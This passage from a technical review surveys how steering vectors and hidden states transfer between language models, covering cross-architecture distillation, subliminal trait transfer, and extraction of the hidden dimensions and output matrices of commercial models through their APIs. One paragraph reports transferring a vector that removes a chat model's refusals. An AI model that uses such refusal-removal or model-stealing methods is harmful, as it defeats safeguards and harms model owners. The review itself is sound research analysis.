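| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model reached 32 per cent with its own vectors and 22 per cent with those from the 2B model. These averages overstate how well the vectors transfer, because the 9B model's own vectors almost entirely failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, while the transferred ones worked. For the other 16 languages, the averages are 37 and 13 per cent.

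Transfer worked better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps. The maps may have had too few examples of the rarer languages, or the two models may represent those languages differently. Fitting the maps on multilingual text would help to show which explanation is right. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect a similar gap in the data, since their web text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

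Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with the same two sizes of Gemma-2. They propose that an affine map relates the hidden states of models with the same tokenizer and training data. In one test, they transferred a vector that makes a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. In both directions between the two models, the transferred vector had the same effect as the target model's own, averaged over 15 replies at each steering strength.

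Their second test used multiple-choice questions with two answers. They measured the gap between the two answers' logits in the 9B model, once with its own steering vector and once with the 2B model's vector. The two sets of gaps correlated strongly across questions for most tasks. But both come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate even if neither vector had much effect. A better test would compare how far each vector moved the gap from its unsteered value.

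They also looked for a matrix that converts a sparse autoencoder's feature directions in the 9B model into those of another autoencoder in the 2B model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which is probably not strong evidence of a linear relation, because unrelated features could leave about the same error. If each feature direction has length 1, a common convention, the 2B model's table of directions has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A least-squares fit from 3,584 columns to 16,384 unrelated rows removes about 22 per cent of the squared norm by chance, which leaves an error of 113. They take the result as strong evidence because random matrices gave a far larger error, but those matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger.

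Bello and colleagues suggest saving computation by running a small model's early layers, then an affine map, then a large model's later layers. But the loss table shows that, with these two models, the combination predicted worse than the 2B model alone. They note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder.

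### Drawing out an ability and adding one

Both Gemma models could already produce German, and the vector only made them do so. Distillation usually has to teach the student something it cannot do. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how far a transferred direction can achieve this for mathematical reasoning. They propose the "Master Key Hypothesis", that a capability corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional part of the hidden space and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model.

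The method starts with two versions of a source model, one that shows the ability and one that does not. These may be a post-trained model and its base model, or the same model with and without a request to reason step by step. The method then computes one vector per layer, either the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at the end of a prompt or the main direction in which those differences vary.

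To map this vector, they run the source and target on n shared prompts and keep the k directions along which each model's states vary most. They then fit a k × k matrix W between the two reduced spaces. If V_S and V_T hold the retained directions as columns, the transferred vector is

v_T = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v_S.

The target receives it at every layer.

The rank k cannot exceed n, because n prompts give at most n independent states. With 100 prompts, W has at most 10,000 entries, whereas a full matrix between dimensions of 2,560 and 5,120 has about 13 million. The low rank makes it possible to fit the map with few prompts, but the map discards any part of the source vector outside the k retained directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that a rank much smaller than the models' dimension often suffices and that the vectors become more stable as the number of prompts grows.

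Which prompts worked better also depended on the direction of transfer. In most settings, vectors transferred from a smaller to a larger model worked better with many prompts from a different mathematics dataset, while those transferred from a larger to a smaller model worked better with a few prompts from the test task. Because the two sets of prompts differed in both number and kind, this comparison can't isolate the effect of using more prompts.

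The method needs no training, only a search on a development set to choose k, n and the steering strength. For a closed teacher, the prompt-based version is the practical one, because the owner is unlikely to also release the base model's states.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The vector comes from the other model in the same row pair.

| Target model | Answer only | Answer only, transferred vector | Prompted to reason step by step |
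|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |

The transferred vector helped about as much as step-by-step prompting did. Both helped little in Gemma-2 2B, for example, even though the vector came from a much stronger model. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method brings out the target model's dormant abilities but cannot add missing ones.

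They also found larger gains when the source was the smaller model. Most of their pairs change both the source and the target, but OLMo-2 7B received vectors from both a 1B and a 13B model, which keeps the target fixed. It scored 63.4 on GSM8K with the 1B model's vector and 36.1 with the 13B model's, though the two vectors gave nearly equal scores on two other benchmarks.

The results for post-trained mathematical skill look more like adding an ability. A vector from the difference between Qwen3-4B and its base model raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent on exam questions, above the 67.8 of the post-trained 14B model. That comparison is doubtful because the evaluation probably understates what the post-trained 14B model can do. It scored below the post-trained 4B model (75.6) on the same test, and below its own base model on another benchmark.

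Transfer in the opposite direction, from a larger model to a smaller one, is closer to distillation. The vector from the 14B models raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 52.3 to 58.9, a gain of 6.6 points, while ordinary post-training raised it by 23.3 points to 75.6. With prompts from a different dataset, the vector lowered the score to 49.5.

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can switch on a procedure but cannot supply an answer that depends on the question. In a model with 40 layers and a dimension of 5,000, one vector per layer comes to 200,000 numbers, compared with billions of weights. The output of a map applied to the student's states does vary with the question, but only through what the student has already computed.

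How much this limits a cheap transfer depends on where the teacher's advantage comes from. Balasubramanian and colleagues draw on research suggesting that reinforcement learning after pre-training mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. They found some support for this in the steered models' answers, which began with a narrower range of words. If the teacher's advantage is this reliability, a few vectors might transfer part of it to a student that has the same abilities but doesn't use them reliably, but they would not transfer an advantage that comes from a larger network having learned more from its pre-training data.

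### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) transfers a direction that makes reasoning models check their work less, across the largest jump in model size so far. Vitenko trained a pair of networks on Qwen3-1.7B. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other rebuilds the state from the description. At 35 points in one worked solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted a continuation of the solution instead. The direction is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

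Adding the steering direction at paragraph breaks shortened the 1.7B model's output on GSM8K by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Ridge regression maps then transferred the direction to three larger Qwen3 models, with the strength tuned separately for each. A strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the hidden state. The second number in the two largest models' names is roughly how many billion parameters are active for each token.

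| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competition | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the output 3.5 to 7.2 per cent longer, so the saving does not come from the maps or the disturbance alone. Measuring the loss from transfer requires comparing directions built the same way. Vitenko also built directions from the mean difference between states before ordinary paragraphs and states before "Wait" paragraphs. On MATH problems, such a direction saved the 8B model 26.7 per cent of tokens when built from its own states and 22.0 per cent, or 82 per cent as much, when built from the 1.7B model's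 states.

The states themselves fared worse. Vitenko mapped the larger models' states down to the 1.7B model, described them in words, rebuilt them and mapped them back. The result explained 0.334 of the variance in the 8B model's states and 0.386 in the 30B model's, compared with 0.632 when the 1.7B model's own states went through the description. (Vitenko did not run this test on the 235B model.)

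These figures include the passage through text. Without it, the two maps explained 58.4 and 68.6 per cent of the variance, leaving 42 and 31 per cent unexplained. Passing through text within the 1.7B model left 37 per cent unexplained. The maps and the text therefore look like roughly equal sources of loss, although Vitenko attributes most of it to the text.

The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. Vitenko compared places where the two models had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt. Differences between the descriptions correlated only weakly with this gap (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19).

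A steering direction can still work after such a lossy map because the engineer can compensate for some of the loss by steering more strongly. If the mapped vector is only partly aligned with the relevant direction in the target model, scaling it up can move the activations just as far along that direction, though it also moves them further in irrelevant ones. The engineer cannot make this adjustment to the states that a student trains on.

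### Across families and architectures

All the transfers above stay within one model family. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using last-token states from 12,800 neutral texts. They tested probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and for positive sentiment, in 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model.

Sadeghi and Becker scored probes by the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the advantage over guessing of the target's own probes. They compared steering effects at the strength where each vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. Transferred mean differences, used as steering vectors, had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own vectors. In 11 of the 12 combinations,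 the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector. They conclude that the models are more similar in how to read a concept than in how to change it.

It is plausible but uncertain that probes transfer better than steering directions. The target's own probes were almost perfect, which pushes the probe percentages towards 100. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat steering in 9 of 12 combinations. However, nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The combinations also share three models, so they are far from independent. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about the two concepts, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

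For an outsider, these results favour reading the teacher over transferring steering directions from it. Every transferred steering vector was weaker than the one built directly in the target model, and the same labelled texts are enough to build one in the student. Transferring a vector makes sense when the student cannot show the contrast on its own, but such a student may also lack the ability that the vector is meant to bring out.

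*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) makes a stronger claim about architecture, based on Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three process each token using only the text before it, like the models above. FLAN-T5's states came from its encoder, which also uses the text that follows. A small nonlinear network mapped middle-layer states from one model to another. A mapping counted as correct if, among 20 candidates, the mapped state of a question was closest to the target model's own state for that question.

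For the three model pairs without FLAN-T5, the mapping found the right question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. For the one pair with FLAN-T5, the mapping from Qwen2 into FLAN-T5 was exactly at chance. This is weak evidence that an encoder is harder to map into, because it comes from 20 questions and one small source model.

Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted mapped states into the target while it wrote and checked whether the new text resembled the question given to the source. With Qwen2 as the source and Phi-3 as the target, this worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. It never worked in either pair with Mistral as the target. Even in the successful trials the resemblance was loose. For example, after a question about the wheels of a bicycle, the target wrote about the number of legs on animals.

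Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but the experiment cannot establish this. Phi-3 and Mistral are both transformers that read from left to right, and they also differ in size and only one has had instruction training. Cárdenas Piepereit lists both differences as possible causes, along with the choice of layer and the reduced numerical precision. Inserting Mistral's own state for a question would help show whether the method can influence Mistral at all.

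None of the experiments in this section includes a pure state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. Such models would be a harder test of the claim that architecture does not matter. The closest evidence is Grant's counting experiment, where swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed because only the recurrent network stored a running count. A teacher that computes the same answer differently from the student may likewise lack counterparts for some of the student's directions.

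## Training a student on the hidden states of a differently built teacher

A fitted map can only transform information already in the student's states, so the student can capture anything else in the teacher's states only if its weights change. The compute needed for alignment depends on how much training that takes.

### Why a map adds no capability

An affine map sends the student's state h to Mh + b. If the student's dimension is 640 and the teacher's is 2,560, M has rank at most 640, so every mapped state lies in a 640-dimensional affine subspace of the teacher's space. Any variation in the teacher's states outside that subspace remains in the residual. This limit may be mild in practice, because real states vary much more in some directions than in others.

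A stricter limit applies inside the slice, because the map can predict each of the teacher's numbers only as a weighted sum of the student's numbers plus a constant. Suppose a text makes two claims, and the student's state (a, b) has a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. The teacher's state includes a number c that is 1 when exactly one claim is true and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, c is uncorrelated with both a and b, so the best affine prediction of c is ½ for every text. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the entire variance of c.

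By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing of a state can increase the information it carries about the input. This applies to maps but is too weak to explain their limits. In the example, a and b together determine c, so the inequality permits a perfect recovery that no affine map can achieve. Similarly, a state that records only the digits of the factors in 3,863 × 7,919 carries all the information needed to determine the product. The inequality does not distinguish this state from one that contains the product, although a weak model may be unable to compute the product from the factors.

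At the last layer the argument is exact. If G is the teacher's output matrix, the logits computed from a mapped state are

G(Mh + b) = (GM)h + Gb,

which is the student with a different output layer (leaving aside the final normalization). This is consistent with the hybrids of Gorbett and Jana, which scored about as well as their source models or somewhat worse. In the middle of a network, the teacher's later layers could do further computation on the mapped states, but the owner of a closed teacher keeps those layers.

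### How the residual trains the student

Each step of hidden-state training computes the error e = Mh + b − t, where h is the student's state, M and b are the projector's weights and bias, and t is the teacher's state. The training algorithm adjusts the projector to reduce this error. It also backpropagates the gradient with respect to h, which is proportional to Mᵀe, to update the weights of the student's layers below.

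In the four-input example from the first section, the student's states are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0), while the teacher's are (0,2), (−2,0), (−2,2) and (0,−2). The best linear projector M for all four sends (x, y) to (−2y, 0.4x + 0.8y), so it sends both the first and the fourth input to (0, 0.4). The second coordinate is 1.6 too low for the first input and 2.4 too high for the fourth. Multiplying these errors by −Mᵀ gives an update direction of (0.64, 1.28) for the first student state and (−0.96, −1.92) for the fourth. The loss therefore moves the two student states apart, which changing the projector cannot do.

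The amount of training this takes depends on the student's lower layers. If one of them already distinguishes the two inputs, a small change to the weights may be enough to pass the difference to the higher layers. If the student has to learn a new computation, such as c, or a new fact, it needs enough examples to learn it. The teacher's state may reduce the number required by giving a detailed target for each example.

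The projector also blocks part of the error from reaching the student, because any part of e that is perpendicular to every column of M contributes nothing to Mᵀe. With a 640-dimensional student and a 2,560-dimensional teacher, at least 1,920 dimensions of the error have no effect on the student at any given step, though updates to M can change which ones.

### A projector that learns in the student's place

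Swift and Psounis suspected that even a linear projector absorbs some of the alignment meant for the student. A nonlinear one can absorb new computations as well. In the example with two claims,

c = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

which gives 0 when both claims are false, 1 when one is true and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. A projector with one ReLU layer can learn this and bring the loss to zero while the student's state stays (a, b). With a linear projector, the loss can't fall below 0.25 until the student's own weights compute c.

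Projectors of this type are common. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) converts the student's states with a linear layer, a normalization step, a ReLU and a second linear layer.

A flexible projector may also help, since a student forced to copy every peculiarity of the teacher's states may lose useful properties of its own. For this reason, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Architecture Distillation Made Simple with Redundancy Suppression*, insert a small two-layer module between the student and the loss. They tested it on two pairs of image classifiers whose states had equal dimensions, which allowed the student to train without the module. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.68 and 0.80 points. The module therefore helped a little, but this test didn't compare it with a linear projector, which might have done as well.

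To check whether the projector absorbed the alignment loss, an engineer could discard it after training, freeze the student and fit a new linear map from the student's states to the teacher's. If the held-out residual is no smaller than that of a map fitted the same way before training, the training did not bring the student's states linearly closer to the teacher's.

### Image classifiers from different families

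Most experiments with differently built teachers use image classifiers from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP networks. Vision transformers combine information from different image patches through attention, while MLP networks do this with fixed matrices. A common benchmark has 12 teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and 15 on ImageNet, and the teacher and student in each pair come from different families.

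*HACD* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects results for many methods. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

| Method | What the student matches | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitNets | Hidden states, through a projector | −5.20 | +1.14 |
| RKD | Relations between inputs, measured in hidden states | −1.40 | −0.37 |
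| CRD | Which teacher state belongs to which input | −0.02 | −1.77 |
| KD | Output probabilities | +3.17 | +1.56 |
| OFA | The teacher's outputs, at several depths of the student | +7.47 | +2.20 |
| RSD | The last hidden state, by correlations | +10.69 | +2.34 |
| HACD | Relations between inputs, measured in outputs | +11.99 | +2.89 |

RKD trains the student to arrange inputs relative to one another as the teacher does, which is close to what similarity scores measure. On average, students trained with RKD did worse than students trained without a teacher, which is evidence against the idea that a more teacher-like geometry is valuable in itself.

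Results varied widely between teacher-student pairs, however. CRD's average change on CIFAR-100 was near zero because the six convolutional students gained about 4 points and the other six lost about 4. FitNets, the simplest form of hidden-state matching, failed mainly with one teacher, a recent convolutional network called ConvNeXt-T. That teacher's three students lost 7, 21 and 49 points, while the other nine students gained 1.6 on average.

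Differences between architecture families can't fully explain the failures with ConvNeXt-T. On ImageNet, three types of student trained with the same method gained 1.5 to 3.7 points from one convolutional teacher, ResNet-50, but lost 0.7 to 2.0 points with another, ConvNeXt-T. Something particular to ConvNeXt-T's hidden states, or to the training settings used with it, must be responsible.

### Mismatched scale and conflicting gradients

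A student may learn poorly from a differently built teacher partly because their hidden states differ in magnitude. Yang, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge Distillation via Geometry Decoupling and Momentum-Aware Gradient Regulation*, found that the states of Swin-T, a vision transformer, are much larger than those of ResNet-18, a convolutional student. They argue that the student wastes capacity on matching this scale instead of the directions of the states. Their projector therefore normalizes each student state before a final matrix converts it to class scores.

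They also address conflicts between the label loss and the teacher's loss. For each image, they compute the cosine between the directions in which the two losses would push the student's outputs, and they keep a running average of these cosines. If an image's cosine falls well below the average, they reduce the weight of the teacher's loss on that image. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the cosine is −0.2, the shortfall is 0.5, and the weight drops from 1 by a fixed multiple of 0.5.

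Normalization raised accuracy on the Swin-T and ResNet-18 pair to 82.39 per cent, compared with 80.54 for OFA, the method it builds on. It beat OFA on 11 of the 12 CIFAR-100 pairs. The explanation that normalization helps the student match the size of the teacher's hidden states is less convincing, because OFA's loss takes only output probabilities from the teacher and never requires that match. Normalization may help for another reason, such as making the student's own auxiliary layers easier to train.

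### Matching correlations instead of states

Zhang and colleagues assume that two architectures trained on the same images share some information and that each adds patterns of its own, which the other should not copy. Their method, RSD, uses only the last hidden state before the classifier. This state is a single vector in every architecture family, so the method suits a teacher of unknown design.

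For a batch of images, the method computes the correlation between every entry of the teacher's state and every entry of the student's state after the two-layer module. The loss pushes the correlations between matching entries towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. On the Swin-T and ResNet-18 pair, the first part of the loss alone raised accuracy from 74.01 to 80.65 per cent, and both parts together raised it to 83.92 per cent.

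Because of the second part, the best student under this loss is not a copy of the teacher. If two entries of the teacher's state have a correlation of 0.8, a perfect copy would have the same correlation across the two models, and the loss would penalize it. The most successful hidden-state method in the table therefore optimizes for something other than the smallest residual.

HACD compares the teacher's and student's output probabilities rather than their hidden states. Wang and Zhou soften the teacher's probabilities, subtract the uniform distribution and scale the result to length 1, then do the same for the student. The student is trained to make its vector for an image closer to the teacher's vector for that image than to the teacher's vectors for the other images in the batch. HACD beat RSD by 1.08 to 3.26 points on the six pairs with convolutional students, but RSD beat HACD by 0.44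 and 2.37 points on the two pairs with MLP students.

These margins are less certain than they look, because most of the figures for other methods come from earlier papers with different training settings. When Wang and Zhou reran ordinary output matching (KD) in their own setup, its accuracy rose from 78.74 to 79.68 per cent for Swin-T and ResNet-18, and from 72.99 to 81.21 per cent for ConvNeXt-T and a small transformer student. This cut HACD's advantage over KD on the second pair from 9.5 points to 1.3, and the change of settings raised accuracy there by more than most of the methods in the table did.

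Applying the same loss to outputs and to hidden states is the cleanest test of whether hidden states add anything. Zhang and colleagues did this with RSD on three pairs, which reached 83.23, 77.22 and 81.15 per cent with outputs and 83.92, 78.50 and 84.21 per cent with hidden states. But elsewhere they report 76.45 for what appears to be the same hidden-state setup on the second pair, which would put hidden states below outputs there. Hidden states seem to improve on outputs by up to three points, and sometimes not at all.

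The results also give little evidence on whether these methods reduce the computation needed for training. All the HACD students on CIFAR-100 started from random weights and trained for 300 passes through the data, the same schedule that Yang and colleagues used. The gains are therefore in accuracy after a full training run, not in the length of the run. Some methods also add many weights to train. In one ImageNet pair, OFA's projectors had 28.2 million weights, while the student had 9.6 million.

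### Better students with different states

A student can also learn from a differently built teacher without coming to resemble it. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared the layers of students and teachers after distillation. When both were ResNets, the student's states became more like the teacher's, and matching outputs increased the similarity more than matching a hidden layer did. When the teacher was a small Swin transformer and the student a ResNet-18, the student improved, but its states did not become similar to the teacher's.

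Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with CKA and found that RSD clearly increased it between a ConvNeXt-T teacher and an MLP student. With a transformer teacher and MobileNetV2, a small convolutional student, RSD left some early layers less similar than OFA did, but its accuracy was about 3 points higher.

Other researchers do not align the two sets of states directly. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation*, report that matching a convolutional student's intermediate states to a transformer's often fails. They instead feed the student's intermediate state and the teacher's last state together into a small network that predicts the class, then train the student's outputs on these predictions. On the six CIFAR-100 pairs with convolutional students, this method reached 80.8 to 82.8 per cent accuracy, slightly below RSD on every pair.

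### Language models that share a family

Experiments on language models test hidden-state matching through a linear projector more directly, but so far mostly with related models. Pham and colleagues always paired a teacher and student from the same family (GPT-2, Qwen1.5 or OPT), so their results do not cover a teacher of unknown design.

The MTA method adds two losses to an existing distillation scheme. One is the projector loss from the first section. The other compares distances within each model, so it needs no projector. For this loss, MTA groups tokens into words at lower layers and into noun and verb phrases at higher layers, then computes the cosine distance between every pair of groups. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's distances, much as in RKD.

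The students trained on about 15,000 instructions with answers and were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of a reference answer a response reproduces. A GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters averaged 16.5 when trained without a teacher, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher averaged 22.6. DistiLLM, a method that matches outputs, raised the student's score to 20.2, and adding MTA raised it to 21.5. Output matching closed about 61 per cent of the gap, and MTA's additional losses closed another 21 per cent. Adding MTA to two other base methods raised scores by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

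These gains come from using both losses together, so they don't show how much the projector contributed. Overlap with a reference answer is also a narrow measure of what the teacher knows. On one of the four test sets, the student scored 29.2 and the teacher 28.8, but the student is very unlikely to have been the more capable model.

### Does similarity before training predict the gain?

If similarity makes distillation easier, a student that resembles its teacher at the start should gain more, or reach a given level sooner. *DisWOT* (2023) tested a version of this with image classifiers. It measured the similarity between the teacher and candidate students while they all had random weights, and found that this correlated well with the students' accuracy after distillation. A search based on this score could choose a student design without training any candidates, at least 180 times faster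 than a search that trains them. The design that did best when trained without a teacher was not the best after distillation.

Random networks have learned nothing, so this similarity comes from their architecture and the images, like the similarity Usama and Chang measured between untrained language models. The result is evidence that compatible architecture helps, but it doesn't show whether convergence through learning also helps.

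Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared trained networks by altering images slightly to fool one and counting how often the same images fooled another. If images altered to fool network A also fool B 40 per cent of the time, and images altered to fool B also fool A 20 per cent of the time, the similarity is the natural logarithm of the average percentage, log 30 = 3.4. The maximum is log 100 = 4.6.

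Across 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent, the basic type of network influenced similarity most. Hwang and colleagues conclude that distillation can benefit from a variety of architectures. This seems to conflict with *DisWOT*, but the two studies measure different things. A student may need an architecture that can imitate the teacher, yet it may also learn more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own.

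The teacher's accuracy does not reliably predict the student's either. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, the vision transformer ViT-S was the most accurate teacher, at 92 per cent, but its RSD-trained ResNet-18 student reached only 81.5 per cent. The student of Swin-T, which was 89 per cent accurate, reached 83.9 per cent.

Both similarity studies used image classifiers and measured final results, not how much training each student needed. A direct test for language models would fit a map from the hidden states of each of several equal-sized students to those of the same teacher, measure each map's residual on held-out data, and then distil the teacher into each student. If the platonic argument is right, the students with the smallest residuals should need the fewest tokens to reach a given loss.

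### What a shared starting point supplies

Some transfer between models takes almost no effort, but it seems to depend on shared initial weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher obsessed with cats that writes sequences of numbers, and a student that becomes obsessed with cats after training only on those sequences. In the original experiments, this happened when teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones.

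A short calculation shows why the starting point could matter. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's fine-tuning change them by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is the table of how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that change with Δ is proportional to

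Δᵀ JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away, whatever the input is about. Suppose fine-tuning raises two weights by 1 each, and the number sequences depend only on the first. A student that learns to copy the sequences raises its first weight by 1. If the obsession with cats depends on the sum of the two weights, half of it has passed to the student without a word about cats.

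When the student starts from different weights or has a different architecture, its J no longer matches the teacher's, and the argument fails. Plain gradient descent updates a network and a rotated copy of it equivalently, so a trait should pass between two models that differ only by rotations of their hidden spaces. Traits generally fail to pass between different base models, which suggests that those models have not converged on the same representations up to a change of coordinates.

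Even with a shared initialization, transmission is unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a low-rank correction to them. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on whether the test prompt resembled the training prompt. These results are consistent with the calculation, which determines the sign of the first small step but not its size or what happens over a long run.

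*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits formed clusters, so data from a teacher with one trait also moved students towards related traits. Similar traits emerged together early in training and became more distinct later. An engineer who used subliminal learning to copy one ability might therefore also copy related traits, and would first need a student with the same starting weights as the closed teacher.

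## What deployed closed models reveal about their hidden states

Outsiders cannot give a student the starting weights of a closed teacher, and they can rarely record its hidden states. But the teacher's outputs partly reveal those states, because a model's logits contain its last hidden state in other coordinates. In 2024 two research groups used this to find the hidden dimension of commercial models, and one recovered the whole output matrix of two models.

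### Why logits reveal the last layer

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state h, a list of d numbers, by an output matrix W with d columns and one row for each vocabulary item. W has many more rows than columns. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives the example of the LLaMA models, which have hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

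Suppose a model has four vocabulary items, hidden states of two numbers, and an output matrix with the rows (2,1), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). The state (2,1) gives the logits 5, 1, 3 and 1, and the state (1,3) gives 5, 3, 4 and −2. The state (3,4) is the sum of these two, so its logits are the sums 10, 4, 7 and −1. Every other state is also a weighted sum of the first two, and its logits are the same weighted sum of their logits. An outsider who sees only the logits will find that they vary in two independent ways, and can infer that the hidden state has two entries.

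In general, let the columns of Q be the logits for n different inputs and the columns of H the hidden states behind them. Then

Q = WH.

The rank of such a table is at most d, and it equals d once the inputs are varied enough (see the theory section). In practice, rounding errors can raise the measured rank above d, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the logits vary along each independent direction. They tested six open models and found the dimension to within one for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model's states effectively use only 757 dimensions.

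Commercial services that give scores usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the difference between two tokens' scores is the same in both. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proved that the probabilities therefore have the same d-dimensional structure as the logits.

### What two groups recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that their estimates of all five hidden dimensions were correct, but asked them not to publish two.

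| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix only for ada and babbage, with a typical error per entry of at most 0.0007, and then deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues independently spent less than $1,000 to estimate the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

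Both groups relied on interface options that returned log-probabilities and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed would also interfere with aligning a student to the model. The owner widens the output matrix and appends random numbers to the hidden state, with weights too small to affect the predictions much. In their demonstration, GPT-2 seems to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Training a student to match such states would waste effort on entries that can't be predicted from the text.

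### A target in unknown coordinates

Even a perfect recovery leaves one matrix unknown. As with the changes of coordinates in the first section, a model with output matrix WA⁻¹ and states Ah gives exactly the same logits for any invertible matrix A. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with a residual stream, because the earlier layers can compensate for some changes of coordinates. (In principle the remaining ambiguity is only a rotation or reflection, but they have no efficient way of narrowing it down that far.)

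In the example with four vocabulary items, the outsider can take the first two logits as the state. The state (2,1) then becomes (5,1), and (1,3) becomes (5,3). Each new state is the true state multiplied by the same matrix A, whose rows are (2,1) and (0,1).

This ambiguity does not matter for fitting an affine map. If Ms + b is the best affine prediction of the teacher's state from the student's state s, then AMs + Ab is the best prediction of the recovered state. Least squares fits AM and Ab directly from pairs of student and recovered states, so we don't need to know A. The low-cost argument is therefore correct that the teacher's architecture is unnecessary for the last layer.

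The change of coordinates is more of a problem for methods that compare angles. The two states above have a cosine of 0.71 in the teacher's own coordinates and 0.94 in the recovered ones. An orthogonal map or a description by cosines to anchors could therefore fail on recovered states even if it would work on the originals, although the whitened products of Svendsen and colleagues would not have this problem. The choice of coordinates also affects which errors training reduces first when a student cannot match the teacher exactly, because stretching a direction makes errors along it count for more.

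A more basic limitation is that the recovered state contains no information beyond the complete logits. Aligning a student to it is therefore a form of output distillation, with a loss that weights errors differently.

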